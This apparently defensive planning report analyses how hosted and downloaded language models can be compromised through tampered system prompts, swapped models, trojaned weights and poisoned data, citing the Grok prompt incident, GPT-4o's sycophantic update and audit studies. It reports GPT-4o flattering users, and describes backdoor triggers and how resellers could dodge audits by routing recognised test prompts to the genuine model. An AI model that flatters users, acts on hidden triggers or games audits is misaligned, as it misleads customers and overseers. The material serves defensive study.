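A hosted model's answers depend on more than its weights. Providers usually add a system prompt, which contains instructions that the model reads before the customer's text and that the customer often can't see. They also choose settings, such as how long the model may reason. Separate safety filters block some requests and answers, and routing software determines which servers, and sometimes which model, handle each request.

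| Part | What an attacker could do | What a customer might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Load a backdoored or cheaper version | Nothing until a trigger arrives, or a general change in quality |
| System prompt | Add an instruction for all conversations or only some | The same odd remark or bias in unrelated answers |
| Settings | Shorten the reasoning or drop earlier parts of a conversation | Weaker or more forgetful answers |
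| Safety filters | Switch them off, or make them block ordinary work | Harmful answers, or refusals of routine requests |
| Routing | Send some requests to a different model | Quality that varies from one request to the next |

Editing a prompt or a setting is far less work than training a backdoor into the weights. An employee with the right access could add a damaging sentence to a prompt in a minute. The provider also knows which customer sent each request, so an attacker inside its systems could send one bank's requests to an altered model and everyone else's to the genuine one, without needing to plant a trigger in the bank's documents.

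An outside intruder would have to steal credentials or exploit a flaw, then find the systems that run the model. The July breach of Hugging Face showed that the first step is feasible, since the intruder took cloud credentials and moved across several clusters. An insider may already have permission to edit prompts or release new versions, and would only have to get around the review.

A reseller, or relay, passes customers' requests to another company's model. It can increase its profit by secretly switching to a cheaper model, which doesn't require breaking into anything. The reseller approves the switch itself, so the change is unauthorised only in the sense that the customer never agreed to it.

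A customer can see its own prompts, the answers, the model name the provider reports and usually a token count on its bill, but not the weights, the full prompt or the route that a request took. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the number of prompt tokens that services reported with the number calculated for the same text. A reported count that is consistently higher suggests that the provider is adding hidden text. Of 75 services scanned on OpenRouter, 44% departed from the developer's official prompt format, and some of these added hidden instructions. The check takes little effort, but a dishonest provider can under-report the count, and the count doesn't show what the hidden text contains.

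### A tampered prompt: Grok in May 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces in full xAI's account of an incident in May 2025. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then made remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa to users who had asked about baseball or business software. xAI acknowledged that the change had bypassed its review process for prompts.

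The behaviour was so strange that users noticed it the same day. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) and Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* both report that it stopped within a few hours, and Platformer adds that someone deleted many of the replies. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before it posted its explanation late on 15 May. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) carried the news at 4:50 a.m. UTC on 16 May, so the explanation came within about 43 hours of the change. xAI said it had reversed the change but didn't say when.

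The company did not name the person responsible. It promised checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review, which points to an insider, but VentureBeat notes that the motive remained unclear. When some users asked Grok, it blamed a rogue employee. A chatbot has no special access to its provider's records, so its replies are not evidence of what happened. People in a real emergency might well ask the compromised model what went wrong, so an exercise could include a confident but unsupported answer.

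The May incident was not the first of its type. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports that in February 2025 Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed a rogue employee who had pushed an unapproved change to the prompt. In July 2025, Grok produced antisemitic and other toxic posts. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI then removed a directive from Grok's instructions. xAI had blamed the May incident on an unauthorised change. Users could not have told from the posts alone whether anyone had tampered with the model in May or July.

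For planning, the Grok timings are a fast case because the instruction affected unrelated conversations on a public network, where anyone could compare replies. An intruder who wanted to steal from insurers would write an instruction that applied only to certain claims, and only a few people at one company would see the answers.

### Accidents that took weeks to explain

Accidental faults are better evidence of how long a subtle change can go unexplained. The providers wanted to find the cause and had full access to their systems. A deliberate change might take longer to trace if the attacker removed records of it, although a break-in could set off security alarms that an ordinary bug would not.

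Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in its Claude models. In one, which began on 5 August, routing software sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer prompts. A routine change on 29 August to the way Anthropic spread work among its servers sharply increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Users who reached the wrong server tended to stay on it, so some had poor service for a whole conversation while others saw nothing wrong.

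The other two faults began on 25 or 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. In the other, an error in a compiler, the program that translates code for Anthropic's chips, sometimes made the model drop the most likely next token. This fault's behavior changed with unrelated factors, including whether engineers had debugging tools switched on.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August. Its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, so they couldn't easily examine the bad answers. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them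 with that day's server change.

OpenAI found an unwanted change much sooner. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company started releasing a GPT-4o update in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

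The update had passed OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The update included a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have favoured agreeable answers. Honest users had nudged the model in a direction nobody wanted, and a malicious annotator could exploit the same type of feedback.

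Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three further changes that affected Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, in 2026. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the product faster. It announced the change in the product and reversed it after users complained. On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once after a long pause, but a bug kept clearing the reasoning at every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt telling the model to keep its answers short, and a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in one measure.

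Automated tests and several code reviews missed the bug, and two unrelated experiments hid it from Anthropic's staff. The company needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. None of the three changes affected customers who called the models directly through the API, so two firms using the same model through different products could have disagreed about whether there was a problem.

| Incident | Cause | Change began | Fix | Detailed public explanation |
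|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok prompt | Tampering | 14 May 2025 | Behaviour stopped within hours | 15 May |
| GPT-4o update | Accident: an approved update with an unwanted effect | 24 April 2025 | 27 to 29 April | 2 May |
| Claude routing | Accident | 5 August 2025 | From 4 September, finished by 18 September | 17 September |
| Claude stray characters | Accident | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 17 September |
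| Claude token selection | Accident | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 and 12 September | 17 September |
| Claude Code reasoning default | Accident: a product decision that the company regretted | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 23 April |
| Claude Code lost reasoning | Accident | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 23 April |
| Claude Code prompt | Accident | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 23 April |

Anthropic deployed a fix 30 days after the routing fault began and gave customers a full explanation 43 days after it began. Before that explanation, Anthropic had announced on 12 September, in the status page entry *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes and deployed a remedy for each.

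### How an outside audit works

A customer can test a hosted model without access to its files by sending the same prompts to the service and to a trusted reference. A single difference between their answers means little, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. The customer therefore compares how often each answer occurs.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use five prompts that ask for a choice from a short list, such as numbers or colours. Models have stable and distinctive preferences even when asked to choose at random. For each prompt, the auditor counts the choices and calculates:

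χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

The expected counts are those that would occur if both services gave each answer at the same rate. Suppose the genuine model answered blue 600 times out of 1,000 and the suspect service answered blue 15 times out of 50. With blue and not-blue as the two categories, χ² is about 17.7, and identical models would produce a gap at least that large less than once in 30,000 comparisons. The method then combines the results for the five prompts so that one very strong difference can dominate, since some prompts may not distinguish a given pair of models.

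Where the weights are public, the auditor can examine every answer more closely. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, run their own copy of the claimed model and measure how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it:

z = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σ σₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprise at token t (the negative logarithm of its probability), Hₜ is the model's expected surprise at that point, and σₜ² is the variance. The genuine model's answers should score near zero. Mei and colleagues first adjust for temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's token choices are, so that a legitimate difference in settings doesn't make the whole batch look wrong. They then count the answers that still score above 3. If the count exceeds a threshold set by testing the genuine model under 16 to 19 ordinary configurations, the service fails the audit.

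The AgentProv audit examines a model's actions instead of its text. Wang and colleagues give the model a task, such as scheduling a meeting, and several tools that could do it equally well. They record which tool it picks over 50 attempts in each of 20 situations. The audit adds up the squared differences between the suspect model's choices and the reference model's, then checks whether randomly shuffling the two sets of results would produce a total as large.

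Every method needs a trustworthy reference. A customer auditing a reseller can compare its answers with those from the developer's own service. If the developer's service is the one under suspicion and the weights are private, there is no independent version to compare with. The customer could record the model's answers while it trusts the service and compare later answers with them, but this would reveal a change without showing whether the provider had approved it.

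### What the 2026 tests caught

| | Mei and colleagues | Miao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Surprise of each answer | Choices from short lists | Choice of tool |
| Requests per audit | 200 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Cost per audit | Under $0.16, plus two to eight minutes on one graphics processor | $0.003 to $0.048 for four models | Under $1 |
| False alarms | At most 6.9% on any of 26 ordinary honest services | Set at a nominal 5% | None in 36 tests with identical settings; 1 in 15 with hidden prompts |
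| Complete swaps | Not the target of the test | Clear separation across 240 pairs of models | All 630 pairs caught |
| Partial swaps | At a 10% swap, caught at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings | Estimated the swapped share accurately, in simulations | Missed some cases in which half or more of the requests went to the substitute |

For four models that Miao and colleagues studied more closely, the audit was correct more than 99.5% of the time. That average includes 15 substitutes for every honest service, so a 5% false-alarm rate would lower it by only about 0.3 percentage points. False alarms matter more in routine monitoring. A firm that ran the audit every day would spend less than $20 a year at the highest price in the table, but at the nominal 5% rate it would get about 18 false alarms a year from a service that never changed.

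Partial swaps are harder to catch. If a dishonest service sends a share π of requests to a substitute, the auditor sees a mixture:

observed answers = (1 − π) × genuine model's answers + π × substitute's answers

The gap between the observed answers and the reference is proportional to π, the share of answers the service replaces. A test that squares the gap, as AgentProv does, therefore has a quarter as much signal when the service replaces half of the answers as when it replaces all of them. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a service that claimed to run GPT-4o failed the audit when it sent 60% of requests to the smaller GPT-4o-mini, but passed when it sent 50%. With the newer GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, the service passed even at 60%.

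Mei and colleagues' audit is better at catching swaps that affect a small share of answers because it looks for individual answers that don't fit. For the main substitute in each of their four test settings, the audit caught a 10% swap between 33% and 100% of the time, and a 5% swap between 9% and 95% of the time. Doubling the number of requests helped in most cases. The hardest substitute to catch was the previous release of the same Qwen model, run on its developer's own platform. With long answers, the audit caught it no more than 7% of the time, even when it supplied a quarter of 400 answers. An attacker who replaced a model with a slightly altered copy of itself could be at least as hard to catch, though the researchers didn't test that.

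Changes to hidden instructions can lead an auditor to report a swapped model when there was no swap. Wang and colleagues gave five unaltered models three different system prompts, one of them a single blank space. Two earlier text-based audits wrongly reported a different model in 10 and 8 of the 15 cases, while AgentProv did so in one. The earlier audits should therefore be treated with some caution as evidence about resellers. Wang and colleagues cite one by Gao and colleagues that flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models, and another by Yage Zhang and colleagues in which 45.8% of 24 services failed an identity check. Some of those services may have run the right model with an extra prompt. The second audit also found outright swaps, including a service that sold GPT-5 and supplied a much smaller model.

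Mei and colleagues' text-based audit flagged a service known to add its own instructions to the prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. They treat this as a complication, but it is a useful warning for a bank whose provider has promised to add nothing. An audit that ignores prompt changes is better at catching a reseller that has swapped the model, but it would miss an insider who edits the prompt. Miao and colleagues found that even minor changes to settings sometimes caused their audit to reject a genuine model, with large differences between models, so a failed audit can't identify the cause by itself.

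### Why audits miss changes that act on rare inputs

A swapped model answers everything differently, so almost any prompt gives the auditor some evidence. But a tampered instruction or backdoor that acts only on certain inputs leaves all other answers unchanged. If the audit's prompts don't contain the trigger, the suspect and reference models will have identical output distributions, and sending more prompts without it won't help.

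With random swapping, every request has a chance of reaching the substitute model, so at a 5% swap rate, 200 requests would contain about ten of its answers. By contrast, an insider might add an instruction that affects only one customer request in 10,000. Even if the auditor's 200 prompts were typical of customers' requests, there would be only a 2% chance that any of them triggered the change, and prompts about choosing a colour or a calendar tool are nothing like a typical claim form. If one did trigger it, the auditor would still have to recognise a single bad answer among 200.

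The dishonest party can also recognise the audit. Miao and colleagues point out that a reseller could inspect incoming prompts, send suspected test questions to the genuine model and send the rest to the substitute. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping some prompts private and replacing them regularly. In one of their experiments, a small model trained to imitate a larger model's tool choices passed when tested on its training prompts but failed on new ones. Fresh prompts make cheating harder, but an auditor using a different account would still miss a change that applied only to one hospital's account.

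A firm can improve its chances of detecting tampering by testing the model on its own past work. An insurer could keep a few hundred old claims with known correct decisions and send some through its normal account each day, mixed in with live traffic. These tests would take the same route as the insurer's real requests and would catch an instruction that affected a common type of claim, but not a trigger that none of the old claims contains.

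### Version pinning, logs and hardware attestation

Version pinning means requesting a fixed, usually dated, release of a model instead of a general name that moves to the newest version. It protects a firm from planned updates and gives it time to test a new release. But it relies on the provider's promise that the label still refers to the same model, and anyone who controls the servers can change what is served under it. The label may also cover only the weights, and all three of Anthropic's faults in 2025 affected named models whose weights had not changed.

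A firm's own logs can help it establish what happened after a change. They should include every complete prompt and answer, the time, the settings the firm requested and the version the provider reported. These records help the firm date the start of the trouble and find the decisions it must reopen, but they don't show which weights or hidden instructions produced an answer. In the Grok case, somebody deleted many of the replies, so users who had saved copies would have held evidence that was no longer on X.

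The provider's records can fill that gap if they show each change to the prompt, settings and routing, who made it and when. An insider who controls both the prompt and the change record could edit both, so the record is more convincing if the provider regularly copies it to a separate system that staff can't rewrite. Public disclosure also has limits. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, which lets outsiders review each published version but doesn't prove that the running bot uses it.

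Hardware attestation offers stronger evidence about what is running. Some processors can load software in a protected area, calculate a hash of it and sign the hash with a key built into the chip. A customer, or an auditor acting for many customers, checks the signature and compares the hash with an approved one. If the hash covers the weights, the system prompt and the settings, a match shows that the protected area loaded the approved versions of all three.

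A matching hash doesn't show that the approved items were harmless. It also doesn't help if the provider sends the customer's request to another machine, unless the encrypted connection ends inside the protected area. Anything outside the measurement, such as a separate safety filter, can change without affecting the hash. The customer also needs an approved hash from a source it trusts, which for a private model is probably an outside auditor who has inspected the release.

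Few customers can insist on this. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, note that such methods require access to the provider's systems at each request, which can conflict with privacy, safety and trade secrets. They propose a compromise for providers that cooperate. Before the service starts, an auditor trains a small add-on for each approved model that makes the model slightly favour a secret set of words in its reasoning summary, the short explanation that some services show beside an answer. The auditor can later check a summary for those words without access to the provider's systems.

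This method detected swaps between model families and sizes at low false-alarm rates and left the answers largely unaffected. It provides weaker proof than attestation because, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, a provider could produce the summary with the approved model and the answer with another, and heavy rewriting of the summary weakens the signal. They also define a model by its family and size, so the main test isn't designed to detect a trojaned copy of the same model.

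### Rolling back, and depending on the provider

Rollback returns the service to an earlier version, prompt or configuration, and requires no work from customers. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's prompt within hours of deciding that the model was misbehaving, and restored the old model about a day later. The company took that long deliberately, to keep the service stable while it moved traffic.

A provider may still run the model in several places. Anthropic deployed its fix for the routing fault on 4 September, but the fix didn't reach all of its own service and Google's cloud until 16 September. Anthropic's report gives 18 September for Amazon's cloud, but the report is dated 17 September, so that was either the planned date or a later addition. The two clouds had been much less affected than Anthropic's own service, but a firm that bought the model through either one had to wait for both Anthropic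 and the cloud company.

Rollback also requires a good version to return to. The previous release is a sensible choice if an approved update caused the problem, but if an intruder has been inside the provider's systems for an unknown time, engineers have to establish when the intruder arrived and compare the saved weights, prompts and settings with copies the intruder couldn't reach. They must also remove the intruder's access, or the tampering may recur.

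If the cause is unclear, engineers may have to reverse several changes. Anthropic could not reproduce the token-selection fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway, which was a reasonable precaution. But reversing everything can destroy clues to which change did the damage unless the provider first saves the system's state.

Customers can stop using the model, switch to another supplier or add human checks. They can't repair the service themselves, and they can't verify the provider's repair from its records unless their contract gives them access. A contract could require notice of a suspected compromise within a set number of hours, a dated history of changes and a list of affected requests. Without the list, a hospital would have to review every decision the model influenced while it may have been compromised. Even with the list, the hospital would have to rely on the account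 of the provider that failed to stop the change.

Customers of a dishonest reseller can recover more easily, because the developer's own model is intact and they can buy access from the developer directly. They may never learn which past answers came from the substitute, though, since the reseller has little reason to tell them.

### The stress profile: one change, many customers

A hosted model can expose more users at once than any downloaded file. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Most of them were not banks or hospitals, and a change to a consumer product may not reach the same provider's business customers. A fault in the shared service can also affect users unevenly. About 30% of Claude Code users active during Anthropic's routing fault had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server,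 but some got many more bad answers than others.

The same access can therefore support two different exercises. In one, an attacker changes the system prompt for everyone, and every insurer's assistant starts refusing claims on the same morning. The insurers would quickly learn that they shared the problem and suspect the provider. In the other, an attacker alters the service for only one bank. Other customers would have no problem to report, and the provider's overall quality figures would barely change.

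Recorded detection times range from hours to about a month, and the most noticeable change was caught fastest. Planners should keep separate dates for the provider and its customers. In the Claude routing case, the first fix came 13 days before the full public explanation, so a customer could have seen its answers improve without knowing why. An exercise could include a similar gap, with the model recovering before the provider announces anything. Players would have to decide whether to return to normal operations and whether to tell their own customers about a fault they can't yet explain.

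## The four vectors compared

Evidence from real incidents exists mainly for malicious code and provider-side tampering. For trojaned weights and poisoned data, it comes almost entirely from laboratories.

Each entry in the table is labelled "measured", "inferred" or "assumed". Measured entries were counted or timed in an incident or experiment. Inferred entries follow from how the attack works. Assumed entries are planning judgements not based on measurement.

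| | Malicious code in the model file | Trojaned weights | Poisoned training or preference data | Provider-side tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Measured: 108 to 2,807 downloads in three incidents with credible counts | Inferred: every copy and some derivatives, though only firms that receive the trigger fail | Inferred: every user of the model, and perhaps of competing models | Measured in an accident: about 30% of active Claude Code users |
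| Loudness | Inferred: ransomware shows within minutes, spyware may never show | Measured in the laboratory: test scores within about a point of a clean model's | Measured in the laboratory: benchmark average of 58.5%, against 58.3% for a clean model | Measured: users noticed Grok's change the same day, but Claude's accidental faults blended into ordinary complaints |
| Time to detect | Measured: an hour to about two weeks after upload, by researchers watching the hub | Assumed: months | Assumed: months, possibly over a year | Measured: hours to about a month, mostly for accidents |
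| Technical fix | Inferred: delete the file, rebuild the machine, replace every exposed key | Inferred: switch to a clean original or an unrelated model | Inferred: remove the planted examples and retrain from an earlier saved copy | Measured in an accident: roll back, which took about 24 hours for GPT-4o |
| Who can apply it | Inferred: each firm, on its own machines | Inferred: each firm, if it knows which of its models descend from the bad one | Inferred: the developer | Inferred: the provider |
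| Proof that it worked | Inferred: a hash search finds no copy, and the old keys no longer work | Measured in the laboratory: a scan is weak proof, since Microsoft's scanner missed 6 of 47 backdoored models | Inferred: tests with the trigger, if anyone knows it | Inferred: the provider's change records or hardware attestation |

Nine of the 24 cells are based on measurements. Three of those nine come from laboratory tests, and most of the provider figures come from accidents.

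### What the measured figures leave out

The detection times for malicious code cover only uploads that somebody caught. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes a scanner that runs each model in isolation and records what it does to the computer. Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three public sites between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. Four existing scanners, which read files without running them, caught between 29% and 93% of those 41.

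One of the 41 was the fake Qwen2 model with 108 downloads, which Hugging Face removed within two days of the researchers' report. They kept scanning until 19 August and found another 105 malicious models, including one an hour after upload and another after three hours.

Those times are encouraging, but they leave out models that nobody catches. In a sample of 10,000 models, the existing scanners together found eight that Ali and Case confirmed as malicious. Their own scanner had caught five of the eight, and two of the other three crashed before the malicious code could run.

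Download counts are also a poor guide to where a model goes next. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched for the names of 16,977 models that a security database had flagged as unsafe. They found 3,757 (22.1%) in public code on GitHub. The source code of 1,239 applications hosted on Hugging Face referred to at least one flagged model, and developers had fine-tuned 419 further models from the flagged ones.

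A flag doesn't prove an attack. The flagged model that appeared most often in code was one that Hugging Face publishes for its own software tests. Still, the study suggests that a warning on the hub often fails to reach projects that already use the model. None of the recurring code patterns that Nguyen and colleagues analysed included a check of where a model had come from.

Deleting the original upload of a compromised model does not remove its copies. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counted 3,471 models with their safety restrictions removed and 8,164 compressed copies of them, an average of 2.4 each. Many of those copies are under other accounts or on other sites. People seek these models out, so a trojaned model without that appeal might spread less. Three accounts published 52% of the copies, so a recall could deal with about half of them by contacting three people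 or teams.

### How many tests would reveal a compromise

Suppose a compromise shows on a share p of inputs, and a tester draws inputs at random from the firm's normal work. One test misses it with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so:

P(at least one bad answer) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 95% chance, (1 − p)^n has to equal 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is very nearly −3. Therefore:

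n ≈ 3/p

Detecting a change that appears in 10% of answers takes about 30 tests, or less than an hour at 1,000 tests a day. Detecting a trigger that turns up once in a million inputs takes about 3 million tests, which at the same rate is more than eight years.

The formula assumes that testers recognise bad answers. For a rare trigger, recognising them is a bigger obstacle than the cost of running the tests. The *API-TAIL* audit cost less than 16 cents for 200 requests, so 3 million would cost under $2,400. A person who spent one minute reading each answer would need 50,000 hours, or more than 25 working years. About three of the answers would be bad. If the reader also wrongly flagged one good answer in a thousand, those three would be mixed in with about 3,000 false alarms.

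Claude's routing fault in 2025 shows how much p can vary within one incident. The fault misdirected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, so a tester needed about 375 requests for a 95% chance of reaching a wrong server. In the worst hour the share was 16%, and 18 requests were enough. On Amazon's cloud the share peaked at 0.18%, according to Anthropic, and even then a tester needed about 1,700 requests. On Google's cloud it stayed below 0.0004%, so a tester would have needed at least 750,000.

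Real testers would have needed more prompts, because Claude often recovered from its mistakes. The routing also tended to keep each user on one server, which breaks the assumption that prompts are independent. A tester who sent 375 prompts in one long conversation might have reached the right server every time.

Imperfect recognition is easy to add. If testers recognise a share q of the bad answers, the chance of catching the compromise becomes 1 − (1 − pq)^n, and the number of tests rises to about 3/(pq). In one *API-TAIL* experiment, a service replaced 10% of its short answers with those of an older Qwen model. A batch of 200 answers contained about 20 replacements on average, yet the audit raised an alarm only 33% of the time. The formula gives that result when q is about one in 50, which raises the number of requests needed from 30 to about 1,500. (The audit waits for several odd answers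 before it raises an alarm, so the one in 50 is only a rough equivalent.)

More tests don't help when q is close to zero, as it was for the older Qwen model's long answers from its developer's own platform.

Some features of backdoors make them easier to find by testing. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that in their smallest model, a vertical bar from the trigger was enough to set off the backdoor without the word DEPLOYMENT. Suppose one input in 1,000 contains a vertical bar and the bar works half the time. Then each test has a one in 2,000 chance (p) of setting off the backdoor, and 6,000 tests would probably find it, unless the attacker had trained the model to ignore partial triggers.

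A defender who knows the trigger can put it in every test. In that case p is the attack success rate, and a backdoor that works 7% of the time takes only about 42 tests to detect. By the same arithmetic, p could still be as high as about 3/n after n tests with no bad answer.

### How long firms would keep using the model

Consider 20 firms that each send 10,000 calls a day to the same compromised model. The firms' total exposure is the number of calls the model answers before the last copy stops running:

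exposure = 20 × 10,000 × (days to detect + days to remove)

| Vector | Days to detect | Days to remove | Calls answered | If detection takes half as long | If one firm runs its copy for another year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code | 7 | 3 | 2.0 million | 1.3 million | 5.7 million |
| Trojaned weights | 90 | 60 | 30.0 million | 21.0 million | 33.7 million |
| Poisoned data | 180 | 90 | 54.0 million | 36.0 million | 57.7 million |
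| Provider-side tampering | 29 | 1 | 6.0 million | 3.1 million | 6.0 million (no firm holds a copy) |

The seven and 29 days fall within the recorded ranges, and the single day for removal comes from OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o. The other figures are assumptions. The count starts when a firm begins to use the compromised model, so it excludes the months when poisoned text was in a training set. Another assumption is that every firm keeps using the model until somebody traces the problem to it.

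Calls per day don't affect the ranking, because doubling them doubles every total. The totals differ because the number of days ranges from 10 to 270. But if one bank made half of all the calls, the date it removed the model would affect the totals as much as the removal dates of the other 19 firms combined.

Faster detection helps only up to a point. Even if investigators identified the trojaned weights on the first day, the 60 days needed to remove them would leave 12 million calls, twice the total for provider-side tampering. For poisoned data, the 90-day wait for a retrained model would leave 18 million. A sector can shorten removal by keeping good records of which models it runs and where they came from, but it can shorten the wait for retraining only by having another model ready.

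One forgotten copy makes the most difference when everyone else acts quickly. It nearly triples the total for malicious code but adds only about an eighth to the total for trojaned weights. A sector that prides itself on responding quickly to malware should therefore spend part of its exercise looking for unlisted machines.

Malicious code can do its damage when the file opens, and the model may then answer every call correctly, so the number of calls is a poor measure of the harm. For the other vectors, the number of bad answers is the number of calls times p. A changed prompt that spoils 10% of answers would produce 600,000 bad ones. A trigger that appears once in a million calls would produce about 30 bad answers from the trojaned weights and 54 from the poisoned data.

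Suppose the firms also have people review a random share s of live answers and pool what they find. They need about 3/p reviewed answers to catch the problem, by which time the model will have answered 3/(ps) calls. A share p of those calls is bad, so:

bad answers before likely detection = p × 3/(ps) = 3/s

If the firms review 1% of answers and recognise every bad one, about 300 bad answers will go out before they have a 95% chance of catching the problem, whether it is common or rare. At 200,000 calls a day, reaching that point would take about 22 minutes for a fault in 10% of answers, and just over four years for a trigger that occurs in one call in a million. So an attacker who needs only one fraudulent payment approved will probably get it before routine review finds anything.

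### Does the payload matter more than the vector?

The evidence largely supports the view that the payload, meaning what an attack does once it works, decides how the crisis feels. Ali and Case found a malicious upload disguised as a small add-on for a model. When loaded, it collected details about the computer and its user accounts and sent them out over ordinary encrypted web connections, so staff would have seen nothing unusual. By contrast, 250 poisoned documents can make a model produce gibberish when a trigger appears, which any reader would notice.

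Provider-side compromises vary just as widely. Grok's altered prompt was obvious within hours, but an intruder can also read users' prompts without changing the answers. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that the industrial security firm Dragos sent about two million prompts through AI hosting companies between July and November 2026. Each contained a unique fake password, key or web link, so any use of one showed that someone had read that prompt.

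The earliest breach dated from mid-July, and someone was still using the planted keys and links in November. OpenRouter dropped three of the hosting companies that handled its traffic. This was theft, and nobody reported altered answers, so the audits that compare answers would not have caught it.

How noticeable a compromise is depends at least as much on the payload as on the vector, so a planner should choose the two separately. The vector largely determines who is exposed, who holds the evidence and who can fix the problem, but it doesn't determine when the harm starts, how many firms fail together or which part of the business suffers.

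Suppose a bank discovers that a stranger is using its cloud keys. Four explanations lead to four different investigations:

- Malicious code took the keys when the model file opened. The evidence is in the bank's server logs, and the bank can rebuild the server itself.
- A trojaned coding agent sent the keys out. The bank has the agent's command log and the weights, and can replace the model.
- Poisoned training data taught the agent to do it. The command log looks the same, but the planted examples are in the developer's data, and only the developer can retrain the model.
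- An intruder at the provider read the keys in the bank's prompts. The bank's own systems may show no fault at all, and it depends on the provider to establish who read them.

The bank should replace its keys immediately in every case, but its options differ after that. Matsuoka (2026) makes the same argument about AI agents in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. A backdoor, a malicious add-on and a hijacked prompt can leave identical records of what the agent did, yet they require different evidence and different fixes.

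A developer may have evidence of a compromise and not recognise it. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes a backdoor planted with training examples whose only answer was a word of agreement such as "Sure". A developer who searched its data for harmful text would find nothing wrong with these examples.

The vector also limits which payloads are possible. Malicious code runs with the permissions of the program that opened the file. Weights can act only through the model's output and the tools the firm connects to it. Matsuoka notes that a model running on an isolated network can't send data out, whatever its weights contain. A planner who wants trojaned weights to steal records from an insurer must therefore give the model access to those records and a way to send them out.

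### Where the ranking changes

The order of severity depends on the measure. In the example, poisoned data ranks first by calls answered, followed by trojaned weights, provider-side tampering and malicious code. The altered prompt causes by far the most bad answers, at 600,000. Trojaned weights would match that total only if the trigger appeared in one call in 50, and a trigger that common would show up within about 150 random tests. A backdoor that spoiled answers on that scale would therefore be hard to hide.

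A date trigger is the exception. Tests run before the date don't contain the trigger, so p is zero until that day and then jumps to 100%. Trojaned weights would then go from the least noticeable of the four vectors to the most noticeable.

The order also depends on who is ranking. A bank that cares most about what it can fix itself would put malicious code at the easy end, because its own staff can rebuild the servers, and provider-side tampering near the difficult end. A regulator watching the whole sector might reverse them, because one rollback by the provider repairs every customer at once. If 20 banks each have to rebuild servers and replace keys, they will finish at different times, and the regulator may never hear of a forgotten copy.

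### When vectors combine

A real attack can span more than one column of the table. For example, a cloud service may download an open-weight model that an attacker has already trojaned and offer it to hundreds of customers. The attacker never breaks into the provider's systems, but the compromise reaches as many firms as a hosted service does.

An outside audit is also unlikely to help. If the auditor's reference copy came from the same download, it has the same backdoor and the service will pass. The provider's records will look normal too, because its staff approved and installed the file they intended to.

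Hosting makes removal faster. If detection still takes 90 days but the provider needs only one day to replace the file, the 20 firms' exposure falls from 30 million calls to 18.2 million. But rolling back to last month's version does not help if that version came from the same download, and any customer that fine-tuned the hosted model may need to repeat that work on a clean copy.

A backdoored model can also poison another model's training data through distillation, which developers often use to build new models. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) presents backdoors designed to survive distillation. The new model may have a different name, size and developer, and the hub may not list it as a derivative, so a recall that relies on those listings could miss it.

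A single download may carry two faults. In the data of Nguyen and colleagues, one sentiment classifier was flagged as possibly running code when opened. Developers had fine-tuned 24 models from it, only four of which had moved to the safer safetensors format. A firm that found dangerous code in such a file would have to examine the weights even after removing the code, and check the machine that opened the file even after replacing the weights.

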